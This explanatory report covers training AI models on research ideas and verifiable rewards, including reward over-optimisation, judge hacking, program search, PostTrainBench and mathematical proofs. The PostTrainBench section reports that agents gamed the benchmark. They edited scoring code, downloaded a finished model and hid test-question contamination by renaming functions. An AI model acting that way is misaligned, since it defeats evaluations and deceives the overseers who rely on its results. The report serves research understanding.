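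The improvement was also uneven. Experts thought the trained model's plans met the requirements better in 77% of comparisons and would lead to better results in 73%, but found them more feasible in only 36% and clearer to carry out in 44%. No one carried out the plans, so the forecasts of better results remain untested.

The approach trains only part of research taste. It can teach a model to notice that an experiment lacks a control, but not to judge whether the question is worth asking, because a person has already decided that.

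### When a rising reward stops meaning better ideas

Training a model against a learned judge for a long time can lead to reward hacking. At first, the easiest way for the model to raise its score is to do better work. Later, exploiting the judge's mistakes can become easier. The score then keeps rising while the work gets worse, which is called over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation by using one reward model's scores as a stand-in for human opinion. They trained a second reward model on labels from the first, then optimised a language model against the second. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result, the first reward model's score rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence between the trained language model and its starting point, and then declines.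 KL divergence measures how much the model's probabilities have changed. In the rising phase, doubling the gain therefore takes about four times the divergence. Larger language models gained less from this training but over-optimised by about the same amount.

Goel and colleagues saw this happen with research plans. The plans' scores from the frozen copy of Qwen3-30B kept rising throughout training. Scores from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model that took no part in the training, also rose until about step 120, then began to diverge. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. The team therefore kept the version of the trained model from step 100.

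Stopping there didn't avoid every problem, because one part of a score can go wrong while the overall score is still improving. The scores Qwen gave for saving cost and effort rose during training, while the scores Claude gave fell. The human experts later found the chosen version's plans less feasible, in line with Claude's scores.

In some projects, developers can't see the warning. In a tournament like Tong and colleagues', the average reward stays at 0.5 throughout training, so it doesn't show whether the ideas are improving. Developers need an outside judge to find that out.

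*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning easily exploits language-model judges that have had no special training, even in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. Vague criteria are therefore not the only cause of judge hacking.

### Safeguards that researchers have tested

Goel and colleagues successfully checked progress with a stronger grader, but a company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use. Goel and colleagues say such a company would need human experts instead. Each comparison takes 45 minutes, so the company couldn't ask the experts often.

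The KL term in GRPO, which is meant to keep a model close to its starting point, has helped less than one might expect. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not measurably improve the true score at a given distance from the starting point. Goel and colleagues got better plans without the penalty. In their tests on a smaller model, Claude judged 29.7% of rubric items satisfied without it and 23.3% with it. The penalty slows real improvement as well as exploitation of the judge.

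A judge that reasons before it answers is harder to exploit, but models eventually learn to exploit it too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares small judges with and without reasoning, using a much larger model as the standard. All the models trained against the small judges eventually earned very high rewards from them, but their scores from the larger model fell. These scores ended very low for models trained against judges without reasoning, while models trained against reasoning judges peaked higher and declined less.

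Other safeguards try to keep a model from earning high scores through presentation. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took 600 scientific ideas and wrote 15 versions of each. Some versions only sounded grander or more confident, while others lost their substance or gained a logical flaw. Language-model judges gave the version with better substance a higher score only 50.4% of the time. This rose to 75.9% with an added module that identified the writing style and instructed the judge not to reward it. The module also helped when a good idea was written plainly and a weak version of it was written persuasively. Judges then scored the good version higher 89.9% of the time, up from 55.4%. But changing only the style still moved the scores almost as much as before.

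Gu and colleagues went further and had a language model rewrite every idea in plain words before the reward model scored it. This may have helped a little, since GPT-5.6 Terra chose the full system's ideas over those of a version without rewriting in 45 of 76 comparisons. Random choices would favor the full system at least that often about 7% of the time. The quality penalties made a much larger difference, but Terra is a language model and may be biased toward ideas shaped by another language model's checks.

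Plain wording doesn't help if the judge can't tell whether a claim is true. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out that a judge that reads only the final text may reward hiding earlier work and penalise citing it. In a pilot, the judge treated a citation as a sign that the idea wasn't original, and letting it search the literature didn't solve the problem.

The safeguards so far compare one opinion with another, but a judge that predicts the outcome of an experiment can be checked more directly, by running the experiment. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to propose improvements to other language models. Testing every proposal would require training a model each time, so a language model with access to records of real experiments predicts how much each proposal would help, and those predictions determine the reward.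 Developers can test a few proposals at any point during training to see whether the predicted gains appear.

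## Rewarding ideas by the results of carrying them out

A developer can also skip the predictions and try every proposal. This requires a goal that a program can measure and that a model is unlikely to reach without a good idea, such as training a language model faster than anyone has before. The grader only has to time the training. Nobody has to judge an idea before it is tried, which experts did badly in Si and colleagues' follow-up study.

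A developer can use the measurements in a search, keeping the best proposals and asking a model to improve on them. This leaves the model's weights unchanged. Alternatively, the developer can use the measurements as rewards in reinforcement learning, which updates the weights.

### How AlphaEvolve searches for programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to search for better computer programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer first supplies instructions, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores solutions. The system then repeats four steps:

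1. It picks some of the better programs found so far.
2. A language model reads them and proposes changes to the code.
3. The system compiles and runs each changed program, and the evaluator scores it.
4. The system adds the highest-scoring correct programs to its collection.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the process imitates natural selection, with a language model supplying the mutations. If the system kept only the best program, it could get stuck, because the next big improvement might start from a program that currently scores lower. So it can keep several separate populations, or the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. This partly answers the objection to fixed objectives, because an unusual program can survive for a while without being the best.

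The results listed in the survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) include improvements in data-centre scheduling, circuit design and the speed of matrix multiplication. Another team used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on how well computers can approximate the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities.

People still do much of the work that requires taste. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often discovered what they wanted only after seeing early results. Designing an evaluator may therefore take a long time, even if the finished version gives the right score in a second.

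### A race to train a small language model

In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) applied the same kind of search to AI research. They argue that benchmarks should set goals worth reaching in themselves, so that a better score is also scientific progress. Their example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Validation loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. Between June 2024 and August 2025, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to just under three.

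Jin and colleagues started from the leading contestant's code. In each round, OpenAI's o3 received an earlier program, several of the best programs and a few weaker ones for variety, along with measurements such as which parts took the most time. For the first 20 rounds, it proposed changes to the code directly. After that, it described a new idea in words before writing the code. A short trial run caught programs that crashed, and the model could try to fix them before the full training run.

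The search ranked programs by the following score, where lower is better:

s = t × L

Here t is the average time per training step and L is the final validation loss. This score can improve even when the loss misses the target. If a change makes each step take 10% less time but raises the loss by 5%, the score is multiplied by 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945, so it is lower, and therefore better. But a loss that was 3.28 before the change would now be about 3.44, which misses the target. Only programs that reach the target count towards the record, so Jin and colleagues checked the loss separately.

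To prevent cheating, the system overrides any changes a program makes to the training data, the test data or the calculation of the loss, and stops the model from looking ahead at the text it should predict. These rules also exclude some real research, such as the search for a better loss function.

After about 900 programs, the search had reduced the record by about 1.4%, from 175.2 seconds to 172.68. The main change was to store certain large matrices with 16 bits per number instead of 32. Asking for an idea in words before the code led to many more broken programs, but it also produced the record. Other models suggested bolder changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, designed a network that estimates how difficult each token is and spends more computation on the hard ones. The program ran, though Jin and colleagues don't consider the idea groundbreaking.

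The AI's time was a record, but a small improvement by the contest's standards. By December 2025, the best human entry took less than 2.1 minutes, over a quarter less than the AI's time.

### Search and reinforcement learning compared

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tested both search and reinforcement learning. They built a system that takes an idea in plain English, has a language model write the code, and runs the experiment on an available GPU. One of their two research problems was a version of the speedrun. The other was to improve GRPO, using a model with 1.5 billion weights. With ordinary GRPO, this model reached 48.0% on a set of mathematics problems.

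For the search, a model proposed 50 or 80 ideas in each round. At first, half of the new ideas combined earlier successes and half had to be different from anything tried before. The share that built on successes then grew. Within ten rounds, the search had found large improvements on both problems:

| Problem | Starting code | Best from search | Best from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve GRPO (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
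| Speedrun (training time) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human score for GRPO came from students on a Stanford course who were assigned the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat them by leaving out GRPO's clipping rule and another correction, then carefully tuning the settings. This finding is useful but may apply only to this small experiment. On the speedrun, search was still far behind the best human entry, although it started from much slower code than Jin and colleagues used.

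On the speedrun, GPT-5 found better solutions when it searched using feedback from earlier results than when it proposed the same number of ideas without seeing any results. But only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on, while GPT-5 and Sonnet levelled off early. Some ideas resembled research papers from the previous three months, which suggests that the models could propose ideas that experts also thought worth trying.

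Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward for an idea was the accuracy on one problem and 1 divided by the loss on the other, a speedrun, with zero for an idea whose code didn't run. The average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, and the average speedrun reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. But the best idea in each round, which is what matters to a researcher looking for a breakthrough, showed no clear improvement on either problem.

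Much of the increase may have come from the model proposing ideas that were easier to implement. The speedrun's starting code had a loss of 3.255, equivalent to a reward of about 0.307. If every working idea had only matched that reward, an average reward of 0.194 would mean that 63% of the ideas ran, and 0.246 would mean that 80% did. The model could therefore have achieved the whole increase without finding anything better than the starting code.

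Its proposals fit this explanation. By the end, 119 of the 128 ideas in a round used one of two simple changes, compared with 51 at the start. One change replaced a standard component of the network, and the other averaged saved copies of the model. The model's reasoning also became shorter. In the early rounds, ideas that followed longer reasoning had more often failed to run, probably because they were more complicated.

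A made-up example shows why GRPO would favour such ideas. Suppose a safe change always reaches 50% accuracy, while a bold one fails to run four times out of five and reaches 69% otherwise. The bold change averages 13.8%, so over many attempts training makes the model less likely to propose it. A search would keep a program that reached 69% and build on it.

The two methods didn't get an equal test, because the search used Claude and GPT-5 while the reinforcement learning used a much weaker model. A stronger model might have found better ideas during training. The team tried penalising similar ideas, rewarding longer reasoning and showing the model its earlier results, but stopped these trials early when they saw no clear benefit. So the experiment shows that ordinary GRPO can fail in this way, but it doesn't rule out success with other reinforcement learning setups.

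The reward also depended on which model wrote the code. When Sonnet implemented its own ideas for improving GRPO, 84% of them ran, but only 42% ran when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas. A good idea can therefore receive zero reward because the model implementing it made a programming error.

### Agents that train other models

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, was an early attempt to compare people and AI on measurable research problems, using seven machine-learning tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours, the experts scored about twice as high. Those agents are now two years old, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

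*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) sets a larger job, giving an agent a base model, a benchmark on which to improve it, one H100 GPU and ten hours. The agent has to find data, choose a training method and write all the code. It does this for four base models and seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, programming, tool use, creative writing and health advice. For comparison, the companies' own trained versions of the four models average 51.1%.

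The average gives more weight to benchmarks where training by the companies helped less:

w_i = 1 / (company's score on benchmark i − base model's score on benchmark i)

The companies' training added 27.5 points on the 2025 AIME and 83.5 on BFCL, a test of using software tools. A point on AIME therefore counts about three times as much as a point on BFCL, and an agent can't get a high average just by teaching models to use tools.

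In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make a Gemma model better at programming. It collected about 203,000 examples, but its first attempt at training took too long, and it lost nearly six hours. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file and trained again. By the end, the model's accuracy had risen from 0% to 37.3%, and the fees for using Claude came to $4.62. The work required good engineering but no new scientific ideas.

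Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in March 2026, at 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% without training but 18.1% with a few worked examples in the prompt, so some of the apparent gain may come from teaching them to follow instructions. A later version of *PostTrainBench* gives the best score as 27.9%. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had reached 36.4% by November, although the agents in these tests had a weaker GPU and some data downloaded in advance. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5% on one of the base models, compared with 44.8% for the developer's own version of that model.

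Agents sometimes beat the companies on a single benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a Gemma model to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's version. But Google was training a model for general use, while the agent only had to optimize for one test.

Measuring the result doesn't prevent cheating, either. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, quotes Rank and colleagues' finding that more capable agents seem better at finding loopholes. One agent changed the scoring code, and another downloaded a finished model instead of training its own. Some copied test questions into the training data and renamed functions to hide it. A language model checks each run for cheating, and flagged runs receive the base model's score.

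### Unsolved problems that a program can check

*FrontierMath: Open Problems* is Epoch AI's collection of unsolved math problems whose answers a computer can check. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, mathematicians proposed the problems after serious attempts to solve them had failed, and each problem has its own verifier. Most ask for a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check.

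For example, one problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Nobody had found one, but a program only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows to check an answer.

Three people and Claude found such a matrix in August 2026, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* provisionally lists it as solved by AI. Another problem solved that month concerned the Mathieu group M23, an unusual kind of symmetry. One of its solvers said it would be practically impossible to separate human and AI reasoning sharply, and Epoch AI credited the people. In September, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for problems where AI was essential but didn't work alone, and relabelled several solutions.

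An AI solution can also be less impressive than it first appears. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes the first one, which was for a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 and had tried several times to prove. Epoch AI later removed the problem because it wasn't notable enough, and has also removed two others whose verifiers might have missed correct answers. It guesses that 10% to 40% of the remaining problems have no solution.

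An open problem with a verifier already has the form of a training task. So far, only OpenAI has bought access to the verifiers. But GRPO works only if the model sometimes succeeds, and most of these problems are far too hard for current models.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a newer test made up of 68 important unsolved questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models must answer in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each attempt has a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

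With extra attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five of the 68 problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It solved one in all six attempts and two others in one of three attempts each, but never solved the remaining 63. At $300 per attempt, a training group of eight would cost $2,400, about what Mechanize thinks developers already spend on a task. That price might be acceptable, but on most of these problems all eight attempts would probably fail.

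Writing in Lean makes the test harder. When an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, its proof was 18 pages long, while a later Lean version had 1.2 million lines. The Lean version had to include a full proof of a deep theorem that the short proof could cite.

### Whether the 2026 proofs contain new ideas

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs in a set of points that can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed since 1946 that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best. An AI model found better ones, and OpenAI says it was a general-purpose reasoning model. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, but people improved on it within weeks.

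The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thinks people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Wood says the experts who analysed the proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. If she is right, the AI succeeded partly by trying a direction that people had neglected.

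Burnham took a similar view of AI mathematics as a whole on August 14, 2026, in Epoch AI's list of questions for benchmarks. Mathematicians had given Burnham the impression that all of AI's insights so far were of a kind that people regularly have. Epoch AI had written in July that even the most impressive AI results applied known techniques, and that inventing new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward.

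Then, on October 6, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles made of many simple constraints. It implies that, if P and NP differ, no fast method can always tell whether 99% of a puzzle's constraints can be satisfied or only 1%. For many practical problems, this rules out a fast method that does even slightly better than the best standard approximation.

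The proof has a Lean certificate, but people found it hard to read. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, compares the text to something written by a person on psychedelics. Moshkovitz also said that the proof uses a completely new construction. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists it among manuscripts by an unreleased OpenAI model. People supplied the question and the earlier research that the proof builds on.

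This is stronger evidence of originality than the unit distance result. Experts had tried to prove the conjecture for 24 years, so a new construction that proves it can't be something people regularly come up with. But Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer, Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang had also used a new construction, of error-correcting codes, to prove a weaker related conjecture, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. They published their proof in September after hearing rumours of OpenAI's. The AI's result was stronger, but the human proof suggests that people may be capable of having the AI's idea, even if such ideas are rare.

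The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. It predicts where a function connected with the prime numbers equals zero, and had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

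The proof is correct, and the problem is more famous than the Unique Games Conjecture. But the proof is weaker evidence about the AI's own ideas, because some of the decisive ideas may have come from Alpöge's guidance. It would probably count as "human + AI" by Epoch AI's standards.

Credit for a proof can be hard to assign even when a company describes the proof as its model's work. OpenAI's internal model also proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, sometimes predict infinite speeds. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using on a related one. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denies this.

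If Moshkovitz is right about the Unique Games proof, the word "regularly" in Burnham's August description is out of date. It is less certain that AI has also invented new theory, since a new construction can solve one problem without giving mathematicians a new way to think about others. They will know more once they have studied the proof and tried its construction on other problems.

### Who chooses the goal, and what each attempt costs

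All of these proofs answer questions people had already asked. Khot saw that one statement about puzzles would settle many questions about approximation, and the model that proved the statement didn't have to work this out. Rewarding a model for proving a conjecture can encourage new ideas along the way, but it doesn't teach the model which conjectures are worth proving. The speedrun also depended on somebody deciding that training a small model faster was a useful goal.

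A developer could have one model propose goals and another try to reach them. But difficult goals that nobody cares about are easy to invent, so the developer would also need a way to grade how interesting the goals are. Si and colleagues rewarded only how well an idea worked, and they leave measuring interest and novelty to future work.

Running an experiment also costs far more than checking an answer. In the reinforcement learning run on the speedrun, testing each idea took eight GPUs for up to 25 minutes, or about 3.3 GPU-hours. The full run of 68 rounds with 128 ideas each would take up to 29,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $73,000 to $87,000 at the $2.50 to $3 per GPU-hour that Rank and colleagues assume. Testing 5.3 million ideas, to match the number of attempts in DeepSeek's 2025 run, would cost $44 million to $53 million.

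That price is for training a model with 124 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and Si and colleagues did not test whether their changes helped larger models. Rewarding ideas only for results on large models would make the rewards more trustworthy, but a developer could afford far fewer of them. In other fields the delay may matter more than the price, since adding GPUs doesn't shorten a medical trial.

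Finally, solving one problem doesn't necessarily make a model better at the next. A search like AlphaEvolve's produces a better program but leaves the language model unchanged. Si and colleagues did train the model, but with only one research problem in each run, it learned to repeat a couple of simple changes that worked on that problem.

Training on many problems may work better, and Gao and colleagues offer some evidence. They built 281 tasks in which an agent trains a model to perform better on a dataset. Leading models attempted the tasks, and the team kept 324 sessions in which the trained model measurably improved and the agent didn't cheat or make common mistakes. Fine-tuning on these sessions raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on PostTrainBench from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8% in the same setup.

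The improvement carried over to training jobs outside the 281 tasks, though these were of the same general kind. Much of it may come from good practice rather than better ideas. Gao and colleagues had removed sessions in which the agent kept changing its method without examining the failures, or didn't check that the trained model stopped writing when it should. Because the model learned by imitating other models' successful work, the result doesn't show that it can find ideas those models would have missed.

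## Whether training on checkable tasks improves uncheckable work

Learned judges and experiments both give a developer a grade for each idea. A third approach, which needs no such grades, is to train a model on mathematics, code and other checkable tasks and hope that it also gets better at kinds of work it hasn't practised. Researchers call this effect "transfer".

Newer models tend to beat older ones in many subjects at once, which looks like transfer. There are three possible explanations:

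- RLVR builds general reasoning, so practice in mathematics also helps with legal memos and research plans.
- RLVR only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally.
- Developers train on many more subjects than outsiders can see, so what looks like transfer is really direct practice.

All three may be partly true, but they lead to different expectations. If RLVR builds general reasoning, enough training on mathematics should eventually improve a model's research ideas. If RLVR only adds reliability, a developer still needs a grader to identify the model's occasional good ideas so that training can make them more common. And if developers have been training on each subject directly, subjects without graders will fall behind.

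### Giving the original model more attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RLVR adds new abilities by giving models many attempts at each problem before and after training. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Giving models more attempts can reverse their ranking. Suppose a test has two problems. The original model solves each on 10% of its attempts, while the trained model solves one on 90% of its attempts and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the original 10%. With 64 attempts per problem, the original has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.9^64) of solving each at least once, while the trained model can still solve only one.

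Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and questions about images, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained version.

Lucky guesses might explain this, since a model can reach a correct number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that the original model had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. They conclude that the training they tested makes models better at finding solutions the original model could already produce, and doesn't create new kinds of reasoning.

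*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after training. The original model solved each of the 29 within 64 attempts. But the paper also reports that longer training modestly improved reasoning, on top of a much larger effect from better formatting.

### What longer training gains and loses

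Yue and colleagues' result might only mean that the training was too short. NVIDIA tested this in its ProRL project by training a small model for much longer. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, ProRL showed that extra training could extend what a model can solve, but after thousands of steps, the gains shrank and the model sometimes got worse.

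Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, a project that included NVIDIA researchers, then tested two of ProRL's released models with as many as 16,384 attempts per question. They counted a question as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. For the second version of the model, the results were:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models solved it | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model solved it | 48 |
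| Only the original model solved it | 175 |
| Neither model solved it | 793 |

For each question the trained model became able to solve, it lost the ability to solve more than three others. Of the 48 questions it gained, 39 were outside mathematics. ProRL's first version also kept its lead on three kinds of puzzle at the largest number of attempts the team tried, so longer training can expand what a model can solve in some areas while reducing it in others.

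The comparison probably understates what RLVR can add, because the "original" model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Some abilities that R1 gained through reinforcement learning may therefore count as abilities the model had from the start.

Whether an ability counts as new also depends on how many attempts the original model gets. A language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts even a very weak model would eventually write a correct proof. Wu, Xuan and colleagues therefore ask what a model can do in a realistic number of attempts. On a hard set of graph-colouring puzzles, the original model was right 12% of the time and the trained model 96%, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts.

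That improvement is valuable even if the original model could eventually do everything the trained model can. It would be even more valuable for uncheckable work, where a model needs to be right within its first few attempts. A program can find the one correct answer among 2,048 attempts at a puzzle, but nobody can quickly pick out the good ideas among 2,048 research ideas. However, RLVR produced this reliability on puzzles with a verifier, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same training makes good research ideas more common.

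### Where new strategies come from

A controlled experiment in *Select and Improve* (2026) separates learning a strategy from learning when to use it. Models first learned from worked solutions to arithmetic problems. Some solutions went forwards from the starting values, and others went backwards from the goal. Reinforcement learning then helped the models solve longer problems than those in the worked solutions. But accuracy on the longer problems levelled off at about 60% for models that had learned only forward reasoning, and about 50% for those that had learned only backward reasoning. A model that had learned both kept improving because it learned to pick the right strategy for each type of problem.

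So RLVR did more than repeat old solutions, but it didn't produce the missing strategy. One reason may be that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from the rewards when every attempt in a group fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to solve this by adding worked solutions from a teacher. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem and picked 20 problems at the edge of its ability. They then trained the model on the teacher's solutions to those 20, followed by ordinary GRPO, and went through the whole process three times.

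Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, this raised the share of mathematics problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points. RLVR without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. A few good examples can therefore help a model solve problems that it wouldn't learn to solve through RLVR alone. But the new reasoning came from the teacher, and a developer who wants a model to produce better research ideas than anyone else's has no teacher for it to copy.

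All of these models are small by current standards. Dana Moshkovitz says OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture contains a completely new construction, which is hard to reconcile with the view that RLVR never leads to new reasoning. But outsiders don't know how OpenAI trained the model, or what it could do before reinforcement learning. Even if they had the model from before that stage, testing it might take more attempts than anyone could afford to run.

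### From mathematics to other subjects

Whether RLVR adds abilities within mathematics is a separate question from whether those abilities carry over to other work. A model could learn many mathematical tricks that are useless elsewhere, or it could just learn to check its work more reliably, which helps with almost any task.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a model with 14 billion weights on mathematics alone. They tested it on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as programming and science, and on tasks that need less reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage. They then calculated a "transferability index":

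TI = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tasks) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

The relative gain is the improvement divided by the score before training, so a rise from 40% to 50% is a relative gain of 25%. An index of 100 would mean that the other tasks had the same relative gain as mathematics.

After GRPO, the index was 79.6 for other reasoning tasks and 29.3 for tasks that need less reasoning. GRPO raised the average score on tasks that need less reasoning from 45.7% to 53.2%. Fine-tuning on another model's solutions to the same mathematics problems lowered it from 45.7% to 29.0% or 21.1%, depending on the style of the solutions. Huan and colleagues found that GRPO changed the model's probabilities less than the fine-tuning did, which may be why the model kept more of its earlier abilities.

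The index of 29.3 depends heavily on one test:

| Test | Before training | After training | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 182% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 74.0% | 9% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 1% |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7% | 40.7% | 14% |

The average relative gain is about 52%, compared with 176% in mathematics, which gives the index of 29.3. Without CoQA, the average falls to about 8% and the index to about 5. The original model did so badly on CoQA that it may have had trouble formatting its answers, which is easier to fix than poor reasoning.

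Researchers also disagree about whether mathematics is good to train on for this purpose. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports improvement in nine of twelve pairs of training and test subjects, with mathematics helping other subjects most. In *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026), mathematics was among the least helpful subjects. The first paper estimates a model's accuracy after it has finished training in another subject, while the second estimates whether a single training step in one subject would also help the others. They also used different sets of subjects, so there may be no general answer.

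Training a model on one subject can make it worse at another. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes separate training on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Training on other subjects harmed performance in mathematics and science more than in logic and puzzles.

### Habits that carry over

Some transfer may come from better working habits. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained a large open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 programming tasks. The reward was the share of new requirements the model met, or zero if it broke anything that had worked before. The model improved on all six programming benchmarks they tried. On one, whose projects were far longer than anything in training, it completed five of 20 projects, up from one.

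Before training, the model often nearly succeeded. On one benchmark, half of its failed attempts passed at least 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In the cases Mehta and colleagues compared, the trained model read the whole request, tested its work against the request instead of its own assumptions, and kept track of what mustn't change. They conclude that it mostly learned how to finish work, because it already had most of the knowledge it needed.

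Habits like these should help with a legal memo too, and the same group has some evidence that they carry over between kinds of work. In an earlier project, training on office tasks with no software engineering raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. The group works for Surge AI and used the company's own tasks for the training, so the company has an interest in showing that they are useful. Choosing which project to start is also a very different skill from finishing one carefully.

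### From mathematics to conversation

Nearly all of these tests have answer keys, so they can't show transfer to uncheckable work. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested such transfer more directly in *Where and What to Reward?* They trained copies of a model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 prompts each. One copy practised competition mathematics with a verifier. Another answered open-ended chat prompts, scored by a reward model. The team tested both copies on mathematics and on two benchmarks of open-ended conversation, where a language model compares their answers with another model's.

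| Model | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics with a verifier | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics clearly improved the model's conversation. It raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points, about 45% of the 56.9-point gain from chat training. On Arena-Hard, it produced about 71% of the gain from chat training. A model that had not practiced conversation is very unlikely to have improved this much without some transfer from mathematics.

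But the improvement seems to have a limit. Yin and colleagues also tested General-Reasoner, a version of the same model that other researchers had trained on 230,000 questions with known answers from many subjects. Despite training on 46 times as many prompts, it scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval. Chat training, by contrast, kept improving conversation as the number of chat prompts grew.

The starting model may explain both results. It hadn't yet learned to act as an assistant, so almost any reinforcement learning might have taught it to give a complete, organised answer. In that case, more mathematics training wouldn't add much. Chat training, which used no answer keys, also raised the MATH-500 score almost as much as mathematics training did, which suggests that the verifier may have mattered less than the reinforcement learning itself.

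The conversation scores also have a weakness, because they come from language models. A reward model and a language-model judge may give higher scores to the same superficial features, which would exaggerate the benefit of chat training. Length and formatting don't explain the gap, though, since chat training still led by 77.0% to 62.8% on a version of Arena-Hard that corrects for them.

A good conversation is also very different from a good research idea. Tong and colleagues trained a citation judge on computer science papers, and it also improved in other fields. But it was learning to compare papers, and those fields had citation records too.

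### Why benchmark scores rise together

Benchmark results provide broader evidence because they include the large models that companies sell. Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark in a set and compared the rankings. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, agreed almost as well (0.68) as those from the same category (0.79).

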